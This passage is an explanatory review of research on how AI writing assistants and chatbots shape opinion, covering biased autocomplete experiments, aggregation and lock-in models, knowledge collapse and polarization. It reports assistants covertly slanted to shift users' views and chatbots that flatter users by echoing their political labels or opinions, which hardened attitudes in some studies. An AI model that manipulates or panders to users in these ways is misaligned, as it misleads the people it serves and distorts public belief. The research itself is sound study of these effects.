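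In the model, editing changes Ann's message but not her belief. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 1,506 people who wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side.

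The assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by about half a standard deviation, and their answers to a later survey by about a fifth of a standard deviation. After writing with an assistant that favoured social media, 45% of people said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

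A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had similar results with more than 2,500 people. Its topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-written arguments did. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the effect.

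*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a one-sided assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Someone can approve every sentence and still end up with a different set of arguments than they would have thought of alone.

These assistants were much more one-sided than an ordinary editor, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to everyday tools. But even a small effect on writers could matter. In the light-editing example, with λ = 0.1 and m = 0.98, the average rose by 4.6 points. If people also took 2% of their updated opinion directly from the AI's neutral point each round, replacing some of what they hear from others, the average would rise by 8.2 points instead.

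Nobody has measured whether such effects build up as people reply to one another. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups AI editors with different leanings, letting each group talk for several rounds, and privately asking members for their opinions after each round. In the example with heavier editing, people with an anchor weight of 0.5 would move 3 points in the first round, out of an eventual 5. People with an anchor weight of 0.1 would move 5.4 points out of an eventual 19.3, so an experiment that stopped after one round would miss most of their shift.

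## AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

When developers retrain an AI on what people write, it can learn from beliefs it helped to create. The simplest case, discussed earlier, is an AI that follows the population's average. Three recent models cover harder cases: an AI that learns more from some people than from others, people and an AI that mistake each other's beliefs for new evidence, and advice so good that people stop finding things out for themselves.

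### A majority, a minority and one AI

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI aggregator to DeGroot averaging. The aggregator trains on people's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer, which they average with what they hear from each other.

Even without AI, a divided society doesn't weigh everyone equally. Let the majority be g times the size of the minority, and let people be h times likelier to have a tie to a given member of their own group than to a given member of the other. With g = 2 and h = 5, a majority member has ten ties within the majority for every one to the minority. On the same scale, a minority member has five ties within the minority and two to the majority. That makes 11 ties against 7. Ties run both ways and people divide their attention equally among them, so a person's influence is proportional to their number of ties.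 The majority's influence is:

(2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 7) = 22/29 ≈ 76%

If everyone counted equally, the majority's influence would be 67%. The distortion disappears at h = 1, when people ignore group membership. As h grows, the majority's influence approaches g²/(g²+1), which is 80% here.

Acemoglu and colleagues judge a consensus by its distance from the plain average of everyone's starting beliefs. That average is the best estimate if people are equally well informed and their errors are independent, but in that case the distortion has little effect on accuracy. Raising the majority's weight from 67% to 76% increases the variance of the consensus by about 4%, roughly as much as leaving out one person in 27 would. The distortion matters more when the groups know different things. If the majority starts at an average of 100 and the minority at 130, the plain average is 110, but everyone ends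 up at 107.2 after talking, so the consensus loses part of what the minority knew.

Now add the AI. As before, people take a share b of their updated opinion from it, and its own answer changes like this:

a(t+1) = (1 − e)a(t) + e[qx₁(t) + (1 − q)x₂(t)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average beliefs of the majority and the minority, q is the majority's share of the training data, and e, the speed of updating, is the share of its answer that the AI replaces each round. The AI has no evidence of its own. Its first answer is an average of people's starting beliefs, weighted by q, so the AI can change how much each group counts but can't add information that none of them had.

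The table shows the majority's influence when both groups give the AI a weight of b = 0.05.

| Majority's share of training data, q | Slow updating, e = 0.05 | Complete updating every round, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 78% |
| 67% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% |

With AI, the majority's influence always falls between q and 76%, its level without AI. An AI that trains on the groups in proportion to their size therefore brings the consensus closer to the plain average at any speed, as long as both groups rely on it equally.

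Too much majority data does harm for the same reason. Homophily alone never gives the majority more than 80% of the influence, so an AI with q above 80% must push the majority's influence further from 67%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever q exceeds g²/(g²+1), and that the error grows with homophily. At h = 5, the harm begins at q = 76%.

Their proof also assumes that both groups rely on the AI equally, and the result can fail if they don't. If majority members took their whole opinion from an AI with e = 1 and the minority never used it, the majority's influence would fall from 76% to 71% at q = 80%. This is because 20% of the AI's training data comes from the minority, while majority members give the minority only 9% of their attention without the AI.

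Whether giving the minority extra weight works as a correction depends on how divided the society is. In this table, q = 40%, b = 0.05 and e = 0.2.

| Homophily h | Majority's influence without AI | With AI | Closer to 67%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68% | 62% | No |
| 5 | 76% | 66% | Yes |
| 100 | 80% | 51% | No |

At h = 1.2 there is little to correct, and the AI overcorrects. At h = 100 the two groups barely hear from each other, so the AI becomes the main link between them and the outcome depends largely on its training data. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when q is below one half and people give the AI a small enough weight, the AI helps only at intermediate levels of homophily.

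### Why faster updating is riskier

A developer won't know exactly how divided a society is or which groups rely most on its AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for values of q that improve the consensus across a wide range of homophily levels and for every pattern of reliance. Their main theorem is that a range of such values exists only if the AI updates slowly enough.

To see why, suppose h = 5 and the AI replaces nearly its whole answer every round. If only the majority uses the AI, and takes its whole opinion from it, q must be above about 62%, or the minority ends up with far too much influence. If only the minority uses the AI, majority members still reinforce each other's views in ordinary talk, so q must be below about 46%, and no value of q meets both conditions.

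The theorem requires the range of h to start above 2g and extend beyond 20g. For g = 2 and h from 5 to 50, the threshold speed is only about 1.6% per round. At a speed of 1% per round, any q between about 59% and 67% would improve the consensus, no matter who used the AI.

Slow updating is safer because the AI mostly repeats what people believed before it influenced them. This has no downside in the model, because people get all their information at the start and the truth never changes. But an AI that replaced 1% of its answer each month would need almost six years to reflect half of any change in what people knew. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a slow AI would be more accurate about a changing world.

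The standard for improvement is also very strict, because it requires q to work even if one group defers completely to the AI and the other never uses it. A developer that could measure who relies on its system, and rule out such extremes, could update faster. The practical risk is greatest when a company retrains often and knows little about its users.

### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, such as local newspapers, professional bodies or specialized AI systems. Of the two topics they consider, only the majority has first-hand information about the first, and only the minority has it about the second. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. The global AI uses the same q for both topics.

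Suppose people give a local aggregator a weight of 0.1 if it covers their own group's topic and 0.05 if it doesn't. They give the global AI, which has a q of 67%, a weight of 0.1. All the systems update at e = 0.05. The table shows the share of the consensus that comes from the group that knows the topic, which would ideally be 100%.

| System | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
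|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 76% | 24% |
| One global AI | 69% | 31% |
| Two local aggregators | 92% | 70% |

The global AI helps on one topic by doing worse on the other. Its two percentages always add up to 100%, because when the minority gains influence on its own topic, it gains the same influence on the majority's. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators do better than no aggregator on both topics, and better than any single global AI on at least one.

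The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which they average in like any other belief. If they instead had no opinion and adopted the first one they heard, as in the model by Banerjee and colleagues, the informed group would determine the whole consensus without an aggregator.

The second assumption is that the global AI can't adjust q to the topic. A global AI that learned about the first topic from the majority and about the second from the minority would be mathematically the same as two local aggregators. A large language model might do this to some extent, for instance by learning medicine mainly from doctors. The theorem is therefore a better argument for weighting sources by what they know than for preferring small systems to large ones. The researchers suggest studying hybrids of local and global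 systems in future work, and running experiments to test whether training weights have these effects in practice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People in DeGroot's model average opinions without tracking how much evidence supports them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence to the model. N agents estimate an unknown quantity. One is an AI, and the rest are people who talk only to the AI. Everyone gets a new, independent measurement each round, so if they ignored each other, they would all eventually learn the truth.

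Instead, each person tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports, multiplying each person's stated confidence by a fraction u. It then announces the combined estimate, and each person adds that to their own evidence, multiplying the AI's confidence by a fraction v. Both sides mistakenly treat what they hear as new evidence. Ann's measurement goes into the AI's answer, comes back to her as apparent support, and goes into her next report.

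A unit of confidence reported by each of the N − 1 people gives the AI (N − 1)u units, and the AI's announcement then gives each person (N − 1)uv. If that number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last and new measurements eventually win. False beliefs lock in when:

(N − 1)uv > 1

With 100 people (N = 101), the condition holds if u and v both exceed 0.1. At 0.2 each, (N − 1)uv is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so confidence quadruples on every round trip. At 0.11 each, it grows by 21% per trip, or almost 14,000-fold after 50 trips. New measurements add only a constant amount each round, so they soon account for little of the total.

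The group locks into a belief that is mostly an average of the first few rounds of measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that this belief will almost certainly differ from the truth, but the difference may be small. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 20 and u = v = 0.2, the paper's equations imply a typical final error of less than 2. The greater danger is that everyone becomes nearly certain. If the early measurements shared a bias, or the truth changed later, no realistic amount of new evidence would change the group's belief.

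The threshold also depends on how the AI combines reports. Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak because u and v can be small in a large group, but they acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow. An AI could do the same. If it gave 100 people's reports the same total weight as one person's, u would be 0.01 and v would have to exceed 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. The condition is just as demanding for an AI that learns from only one user, because uv must exceed 1 when N = 2.

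### Would people notice?

Lock-in requires people to keep treating the AI as an independent source. That is plausible, since the experiments on correlation neglect described earlier found that people often treat related signals as separate. But those experiments didn't involve an AI that repeated people's own beliefs back to them over many rounds, and in the model people never learn from experience.

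Near the threshold, partial awareness could be enough to bring (N − 1)uv below 1. People would have to discount the AI's confidence by a further 18% at u = v = 0.11, but by more than 75% at u = v = 0.2.

The most natural correction hardly helps. Ann might realize that the AI has learned from her and subtract her own earlier report from its answer. If all 100 people did this at u = v = 0.2, the growth factor would fall only from 4 to 3.96, because each person would still be counting the other 99 people's beliefs repeatedly. To correct for that, they would have to realize that the others had been listening to the AI too.

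The AI's developer is better placed to break the loop. If the AI could subtract its own earlier influence from each report before adding them up, there would be no echo, even if no user noticed the influence. To do this, the developer would have to know which of people's beliefs came from its model, which is hard to tell from text. But even imperfect filtering lowers u, and halving u protects the group as much as halving v.

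Qiu and colleagues mention two other forces against lock-in: people check facts, and AI systems can acquire abilities that don't come from human beliefs. They leave open how strong these forces are compared with the loop.

### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. Their agents were a hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each with a view on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. Each round, another copy summarized all the agents' statements, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, their average rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

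This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents that the summarizer was an expert and how much to trust it, and the agents never received new evidence. Double counting also doesn't easily explain the extreme results, since a weighted average of balanced views should stay near the middle. Something in how the model summarized or responded to arguments probably pushed the group to one side. Some agents became more moderate, and how often this happened depended on the language model.

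To study real usage, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and scored how closely related those concepts were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster after each switch to a model version trained on newer data. Results for the first prediction were mixed. Diversity in these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all subjects, diversity fell in both groups.

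The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches in the data. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, the other measures of diversity in value-laden subjects showed no significant decline, and one of them pointed upwards. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and when they wrote. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and the main one fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

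A sudden change at a version switch is harder to explain with a gradual trend, such as a slow shift in who uses chatbots. But new versions are also good at different things, which could change what people ask. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and assume only that conversations in WildChat resemble ChatGPT conversations in general.

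The measure is also limited because two people can use closely related concepts to argue for opposite sides. A fall in diversity might therefore mean that people were discussing a narrower range of subjects, not that they were coming to agree. Neither result shows that anyone adopted a false belief. To test for that, the researchers propose experiments in which a browser extension alters chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users.

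### When good advice reduces what a society learns

In both of these models, people keep whatever information they start with or continue to collect. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider what happens if accurate AI advice gives people less reason to collect information.

The model assumes that good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge that anyone can use, such as how bonds and shares work, and specific knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how soon they will need the money. The specific knowledge is useless without the general knowledge. People tend to learn both through the same effort, which they make for their own benefit. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants working software, and the public explanation that could help thousands of others is a by-product.

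An AI that gives accurate personal advice tells the programmer what they were working to find out. The programmer then makes less effort, so less new general knowledge reaches everyone else. Each person gains from the advice, but nobody takes into account the loss to others.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Let V be the variance of the error in what the community knows, n the amount of new evidence its members share each period, and d the variance that change in the world adds. Then:

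V(t+1) = 1 / (1/V(t) + n) + d

With d = 1 and n = 0.5, V settles at 2. If AI advice cut shared evidence, n, from 0.5 to 0.05, V would rise to 5.

In the full model the decline can reinforce itself, because knowledge about one's own situation is worth less when general knowledge is poor. Whether this becomes a trap depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Suppose a community that already knows little loses 99% of the precision (1/V) of its general knowledge. The reward for effort falls to about a tenth of its previous level. The community now needs only about a ten-thousandth of its previous effort to stay at the new level, because so little knowledge is left to go out of date. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to a thousandth, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth,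 which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

The boundary is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Below it, more accurate advice lowers the stock of general knowledge but does not trap the community with none. Above it, a community can settle into a lasting state with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the minimum stock the community must start with to avoid collapse. Past a critical accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting point.

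In either case, and under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point, then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately reducing the advice's accuracy. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, a regulator would first withhold AI advice until that knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. In the paper, the first phase is unnecessary if the community still has enough general knowledge, and the cap matters only if the AI is more accurate than the level that maximizes long-run welfare. A summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the working paper, instead describes the two-phase policy as generally necessary.

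The paper also offers a less drastic remedy, which is to improve how communities pool what people learn. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but the returns diminish steeply. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in pooling capacity raises the accuracy that the community can tolerate by only a fixed amount.

### What critics dispute

Some exaggerated summaries of the model claimed that it proved AI would destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the model predicts collapse only under certain conditions, and they make five criticisms of it. The most important is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the model's results depend. It probably varies a great deal. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally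 liable, so they may keep learning even when an AI can answer their immediate question. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, and suggest that compulsory training in medicine makes effort less elastic.

A second criticism is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures that any biologist can use. Kallel and El Louadi cite similar contributions in mathematics and weather prediction. AI might also help people share more of what they know, for example by turning a programmer's private fix into public documentation.

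The original paper already addresses both points in part. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The community's knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate personal advice still lowers that level. In another extension, better AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and the paper's conclusions still hold if that improvement isn't too fast. Neither extension covers an AI whose own discoveries grow along with the accuracy of its advice. That may be the more realistic case in mathematics, where computers can check an AI's proofs, but it seems less realistic for questions that require someone to observe local conditions or try a treatment.

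Kallel and El Louadi's other three criticisms are weaker objections to the mechanism. First, they argue that a fixed division between general and personal knowledge leaves out new skills that people develop by working with AI. These skills could offset some of the loss, but how much is unknown. Second, they note that critics since Socrates have wrongly predicted that new technology, starting with writing, would ruin people's minds, though they concede that earlier tools mostly stored and spread reasoning, while AI can replace it. Third, they doubt that any developer would agree to make its product worse. This is a serious objection to an accuracy cap, but not to the prediction of harm.

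In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and learns only for personal gain. Real societies include older experts who teach, correct and preserve knowledge because others depend on them. Their effort wouldn't fall just because an AI gave good personal advice. Robbins points out that these experts would act like the fixed contribution in the original paper's extension and remove the zero-knowledge trap.

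Even a few such people could make a large difference. In the numerical example, a group that kept supplying a tenth of the original evidence would preserve 40% of the original precision, since V would be 5 instead of 2. But they might not keep up their effort. Many experts share what they know by answering questions, and they would have fewer to answer if people asked a chatbot instead.

The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism but blames the institutions around it. Markets pay well for private predictions and badly for checking claims or reasoning in public, and AI makes that imbalance worse. Fetzer wants universities and public agencies to reward verification and maintain shared knowledge. This proposal fits the model's finding that better pooling always helps, and it doesn't require persuading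 companies to degrade their products.

Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans of which questions people study, rather than how hard they work. In the model, a moderately capable AI draws scientists towards questions within its range, where their findings are more useful in combination with it. The AI then gets no data from beyond that range and stops improving. A sufficiently capable AI instead encourages scientists to explore further than they would have without it.

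Most evidence on how AI affects public knowledge comes from websites. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The study found that activity fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar work on Wikipedia, which found that people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

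These declines show that less reasoning takes place on those sites, but not that people reason less, since programmers may have solved the same problems in private or spent the time they saved on harder ones. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times and measuring what each team shares publicly. The comparison should separate people who contribute less from those who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi expect the second group to matter more for collapse. They also suggest checking whether AI advice gets worse as shared knowledge shrinks, which would test their version of the argument, since the original model holds the AI's accuracy fixed.

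Some of the missing reasoning has probably moved into conversations with chatbots, and AI companies may train their models on those conversations. Other people could then still benefit from what one programmer worked out, but only through an AI's answers. It would therefore matter more whose conversations the AI learns from and whether it can recognize its own influence in them.

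## When AI divides opinion and when it narrows division

An AI that gives everyone the same answer pulls them towards one position. But chatbots can adapt their answers to each user, and one that agrees with everybody could keep their opinions apart. Whether AI divides people depends on how it answers them and on whom they would otherwise listen to.

### Two camps

Suppose half of a population starts at +1 on some issue and half at −1, and everyone has an anchor weight of 0.2. If people give the remaining 0.8 of their attention to the whole population, the average opinion they hear is 0, because the camps cancel out. The first camp settles at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the second at −0.2.

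If everyone now gives a weight of b = 0.2 to an AI that backs their starting opinion, 0.6 is left for other people. The first camp settles at 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and the second at −0.4. Polarization doubles, while the population's average stays at 0. The AI has the same effect as doubling everyone's anchor weight.

An AI divides its users less if it agrees with their current opinions rather than their original ones. As users drift towards the middle, its answers move with them, and the camps settle at ±0.25.

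If each camp hears only its own members, an AI that agrees with its users leaves everyone at ±1. But a neutral AI that always answers 0 would halve the division, because x = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6x gives x = 0.5. The table shows where the camps settle at different levels of separation.

| Share of human contact within own camp | No AI | AI backs original opinion | AI backs current opinion | AI always answers 0 |
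|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.2 | ±0.4 | ±0.25 | ±0.2 |
| 75% | ±0.33 | ±0.57 | ±0.4 | ±0.29 |
| 90% | ±0.56 | ±0.77 | ±0.63 | ±0.38 |
| 100% | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.5 |

In this example, the AI takes attention that people would otherwise have given each other, so it narrows the division if its answers are closer to the middle than the views it replaces. In the fully mixed population, people would have heard 0 on average, so any AI that leans towards its users' side divides them. With 90% of contact inside the camp, the first camp would have heard an average of 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.44. An AI could therefore lean up to 0.44 towards each user's side without widening the gap.

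An AI that divides people can still leave the crowd's average more accurate than a neutral AI would. Suppose 60% of a fully mixed population starts at +1 and 40% at −1, for an average of 0.2. An AI that backs each person's original opinion doubles the gap between the camps but keeps the average at 0.2. A neutral AI that always answers 0 doesn't change the gap but lowers the average to 0.1. If the truth is 0.2, only the neutral AI makes the average wrong.

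### Chatbots on opposite sides

Even people without anchors can disagree for ever if they hear from fixed sources with different opinions. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) modelled people who meet others one at a time and move part of the way towards the opinion they hear. When the fixed sources are rival political parties or media outlets, everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating and never reach a consensus.

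Each person's long-run average opinion is still predictable, because it is a weighted average of their neighbours' long-run averages. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy stand in a line between a chatbot whose opinion is fixed at 0 and another fixed at 100, and each hears both neighbours equally often. Ann's opinion averages 25, Bob's 50 and Cy's 75, whatever they believed at the start. If they fully adopt every opinion they hear, Ann will eventually spend three quarters of her time at 0 and a quarter at 100. A pollster could record large swings even though nobody had learned anything new.

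A rival chatbot can therefore stop a fixed source from winning everyone over, but the disagreement then lasts. The division is wider if each camp chooses the chatbot that shares its politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that some newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are dividing the chatbot landscape, though they perform unevenly. Of the other chatbots it examined, only Grok had changed much in response to political shifts in Washington.

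### When people ignore distant opinions

In the models so far, people are influenced by every opinion they hear, however much they disagree with it. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause proposed a bounded confidence model, in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own.

Suppose five people's opinions start at 0, 10, 20, 70 and 80, and each person ignores any opinion more than 15 away from their own. After two rounds, the first three people agree on 10 and the other two on 75. The two groups are then too far apart to influence each other, so their opinions stop changing.

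*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an "Oracle", an AI aggregator that reports the average of people's opinions. For the five people above, it reports 36. If they ignore the Oracle when its answer is more than 15 from their own opinion, it changes nothing. If they always give it a weight of 0.1, the gap between the groups shrinks by a tenth each round. After 14 rounds the groups are close enough to influence each other, and all five people then agree on 36.

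Rodrigo simulated 500 people whose opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, with the truth at 0.8. The Oracle's effect depended on who had evidence of their own:

- **Nobody:** if everyone always listened to the Oracle, even with a weight of only 0.01, they all agreed on about 0.5. The Oracle ended the division but left everyone wrong.
- **Everybody:** people always reached the truth, but the Oracle could delay them. If they gave their own evidence a weight of 0.01 and the Oracle 0.32, they first gathered around the Oracle's answer and then moved slowly towards 0.8. By the model's equation, closing half of the remaining gap takes about 102 rounds, compared with 69 without the Oracle.
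- **A few people:** without the Oracle, informed people who trusted their evidence strongly moved to the truth too fast for the others to follow, and left them behind. With an Oracle that everyone trusted enough, the whole population reached the truth even when only 5% were informed.

In the last case, the Oracle carries information between people who no longer listen to each other. Training it only on informed people made its own answer more accurate but had little effect on how close the population came to the truth.

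The benefits depend on people listening to an AI even when they would ignore a person with the same opinion. When simulated people also ignored the Oracle's answers far from their own opinions, the population usually stayed divided. Some real people probably do listen, since conspiracy believers became less certain after an AI argued with them.

### Simulated discussions and false beliefs

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements. Language models played the people, who rated each statement on a five-point scale over several rounds. Some groups were made up of similar people, and others were mixed. Consulting an AI told to be neutral changed the average final rating by 0.123 points in the uniform groups and 0.069 in the mixed ones. This fits the two-camp example, where a neutral AI matters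 more when people mostly hear their own side.

Knowing details from the user's profile, such as their religion, made an AI more influential, but only if it took a side. In mixed groups, an AI told to disagree changed ratings by 0.123 points without the profile and 0.211 with it.

These figures show how far ratings moved, but not whether they moved towards the middle. The uniform groups also had four people instead of seven, which may explain some of the difference.

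The result depends on language models responding to each other as people would, but they may be persuaded too easily. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), two communities of model agents with opposite views moved towards each other by default, and stayed apart only when the researchers gave them confirmation bias. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agents could stay divided along identity lines, while four newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, tended to form a consensus. A simulation could therefore show AI resolving a division that would persist among real people.

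Averaging models also leave out the possibility that a society gets stuck in a false belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models people who talk to flattering chatbots and to their neighbours. Each person's belief can settle in a true state or a false one, and neighbours pull each other's beliefs closer together. In the simulations, society stayed in the false state unless some well-connected "teachers" moved steadily towards the truth. Once the teachers' pull passed a threshold, the false state stopped being stable and society as a whole shifted to the true one.

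The researchers also held constant the teachers' speed multiplied by their share of social links. A few fast teachers worked better than many slow ones if the teachers' initial belief was further from the truth than society's average belief at the tipping point.

The two stable states and the strong conformity are assumptions and were not measured in chatbot users. The teachers' certainty about the truth also grows without limit, so their pull must eventually be strong enough to move society out of its current state. If their certainty stopped growing at an ordinary level, society could stay in that state.

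### Whether chatbots agree with their users

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) found that five early language models agreed with opinionated statements about three times as often as they disagreed. How often newer chatbots agree varies much more by topic and user.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six AI systems. The users revealed a randomly assigned political view during small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the results for abortion, scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

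| System | Answers that took no position | Average position, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma | 100% | none |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek and Mistral had leaned towards users' views in earlier replies before refusing to answer a direct question, so a refusal didn't always mean the model had stayed neutral.

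GPT's answers show how the same chatbot could widen or narrow division, depending on whom people otherwise hear. On the two-camp scale, with liberals at +1, its answers are about +0.68 to strong liberals and −0.04 to strong conservatives. Suppose both camps give it a weight of 0.2 and have the same anchors as before. In a fully mixed population, the camps settle at 0.43 and −0.11, a gap about a third wider than without AI. If people otherwise hear only their own camp, the camps settle at 0.84 and −0.52, a gap about a third narrower. In both cases, the population's average moves 0.16 towards the liberal side, because GPT agrees more with liberals.

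On climate change, five of the six systems stayed close to the scientific consensus with nearly every user they answered, though Gemma often declined to answer sceptics. Grok's score, on a scale where 10 matches the consensus, fell from 9.6 for users who revealed no politics to 6.8 for strong sceptics. Every system readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on politics looks like a choice by developers. Developers can also change how a system responds to political views. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives about abortion, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives.

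A chatbot may respond to who the user is as well as to what they say. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. All 13 shifted towards the views they associated with a user's political label, even when the user gave no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models most sensitive to labels tended to be least sensitive to opinions. When a user labelled as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10.

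In the two-camp example, a model that follows labels keeps pushing people toward their group's usual position, even after they have moved away from it. It is therefore more like the AI that backs original opinions, which settles the mixed camps at ±0.4, than the AI that follows current opinions, which settles them at ±0.25.

These studies used scripted users and, mostly, AI judges. *AI Pandering* used a partly similar method, with language models playing the users, and found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. None of the three compared the chatbots with the people their users might have talked to instead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* compared 11 models with humans and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. But those cases concerned personal conduct, where a friend's politics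 hardly matters.

### Whether conversations moderate or harden opinions

A chatbot can lean towards a user's views and still be less extreme than the user. Burn-Murdoch's analysis for the Financial Times found that all the major chatbots steer conversations away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, from beSpacific, reports that Grok steers towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steer towards the centre-left. It also reports that the moderating effect remains when the chatbot knows the user's politics.

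In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how talking to an AI affects what people choose. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and supporting public policies. They said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to an AI or went straight to their final choice. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push those choices apart.

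The AI's mix of arguments may explain this. If every argument counted equally, giving 63% more arguments for one side would put the AI only about 0.24 of the way from neutral to that side. Someone who already leaned strongly would probably hear more opposing arguments than they had thought of alone. The AI also improved people's accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

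When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank so much that people's choices were about as far apart as without AI. The comparison group decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether an AI moderates people more than a conversation with a friend or an opponent would. Most of the tasks were also less tied to people's identities than party politics is.

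In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in that study had no effect. Ordinary chatbots therefore seem less dangerous than ones built to please.

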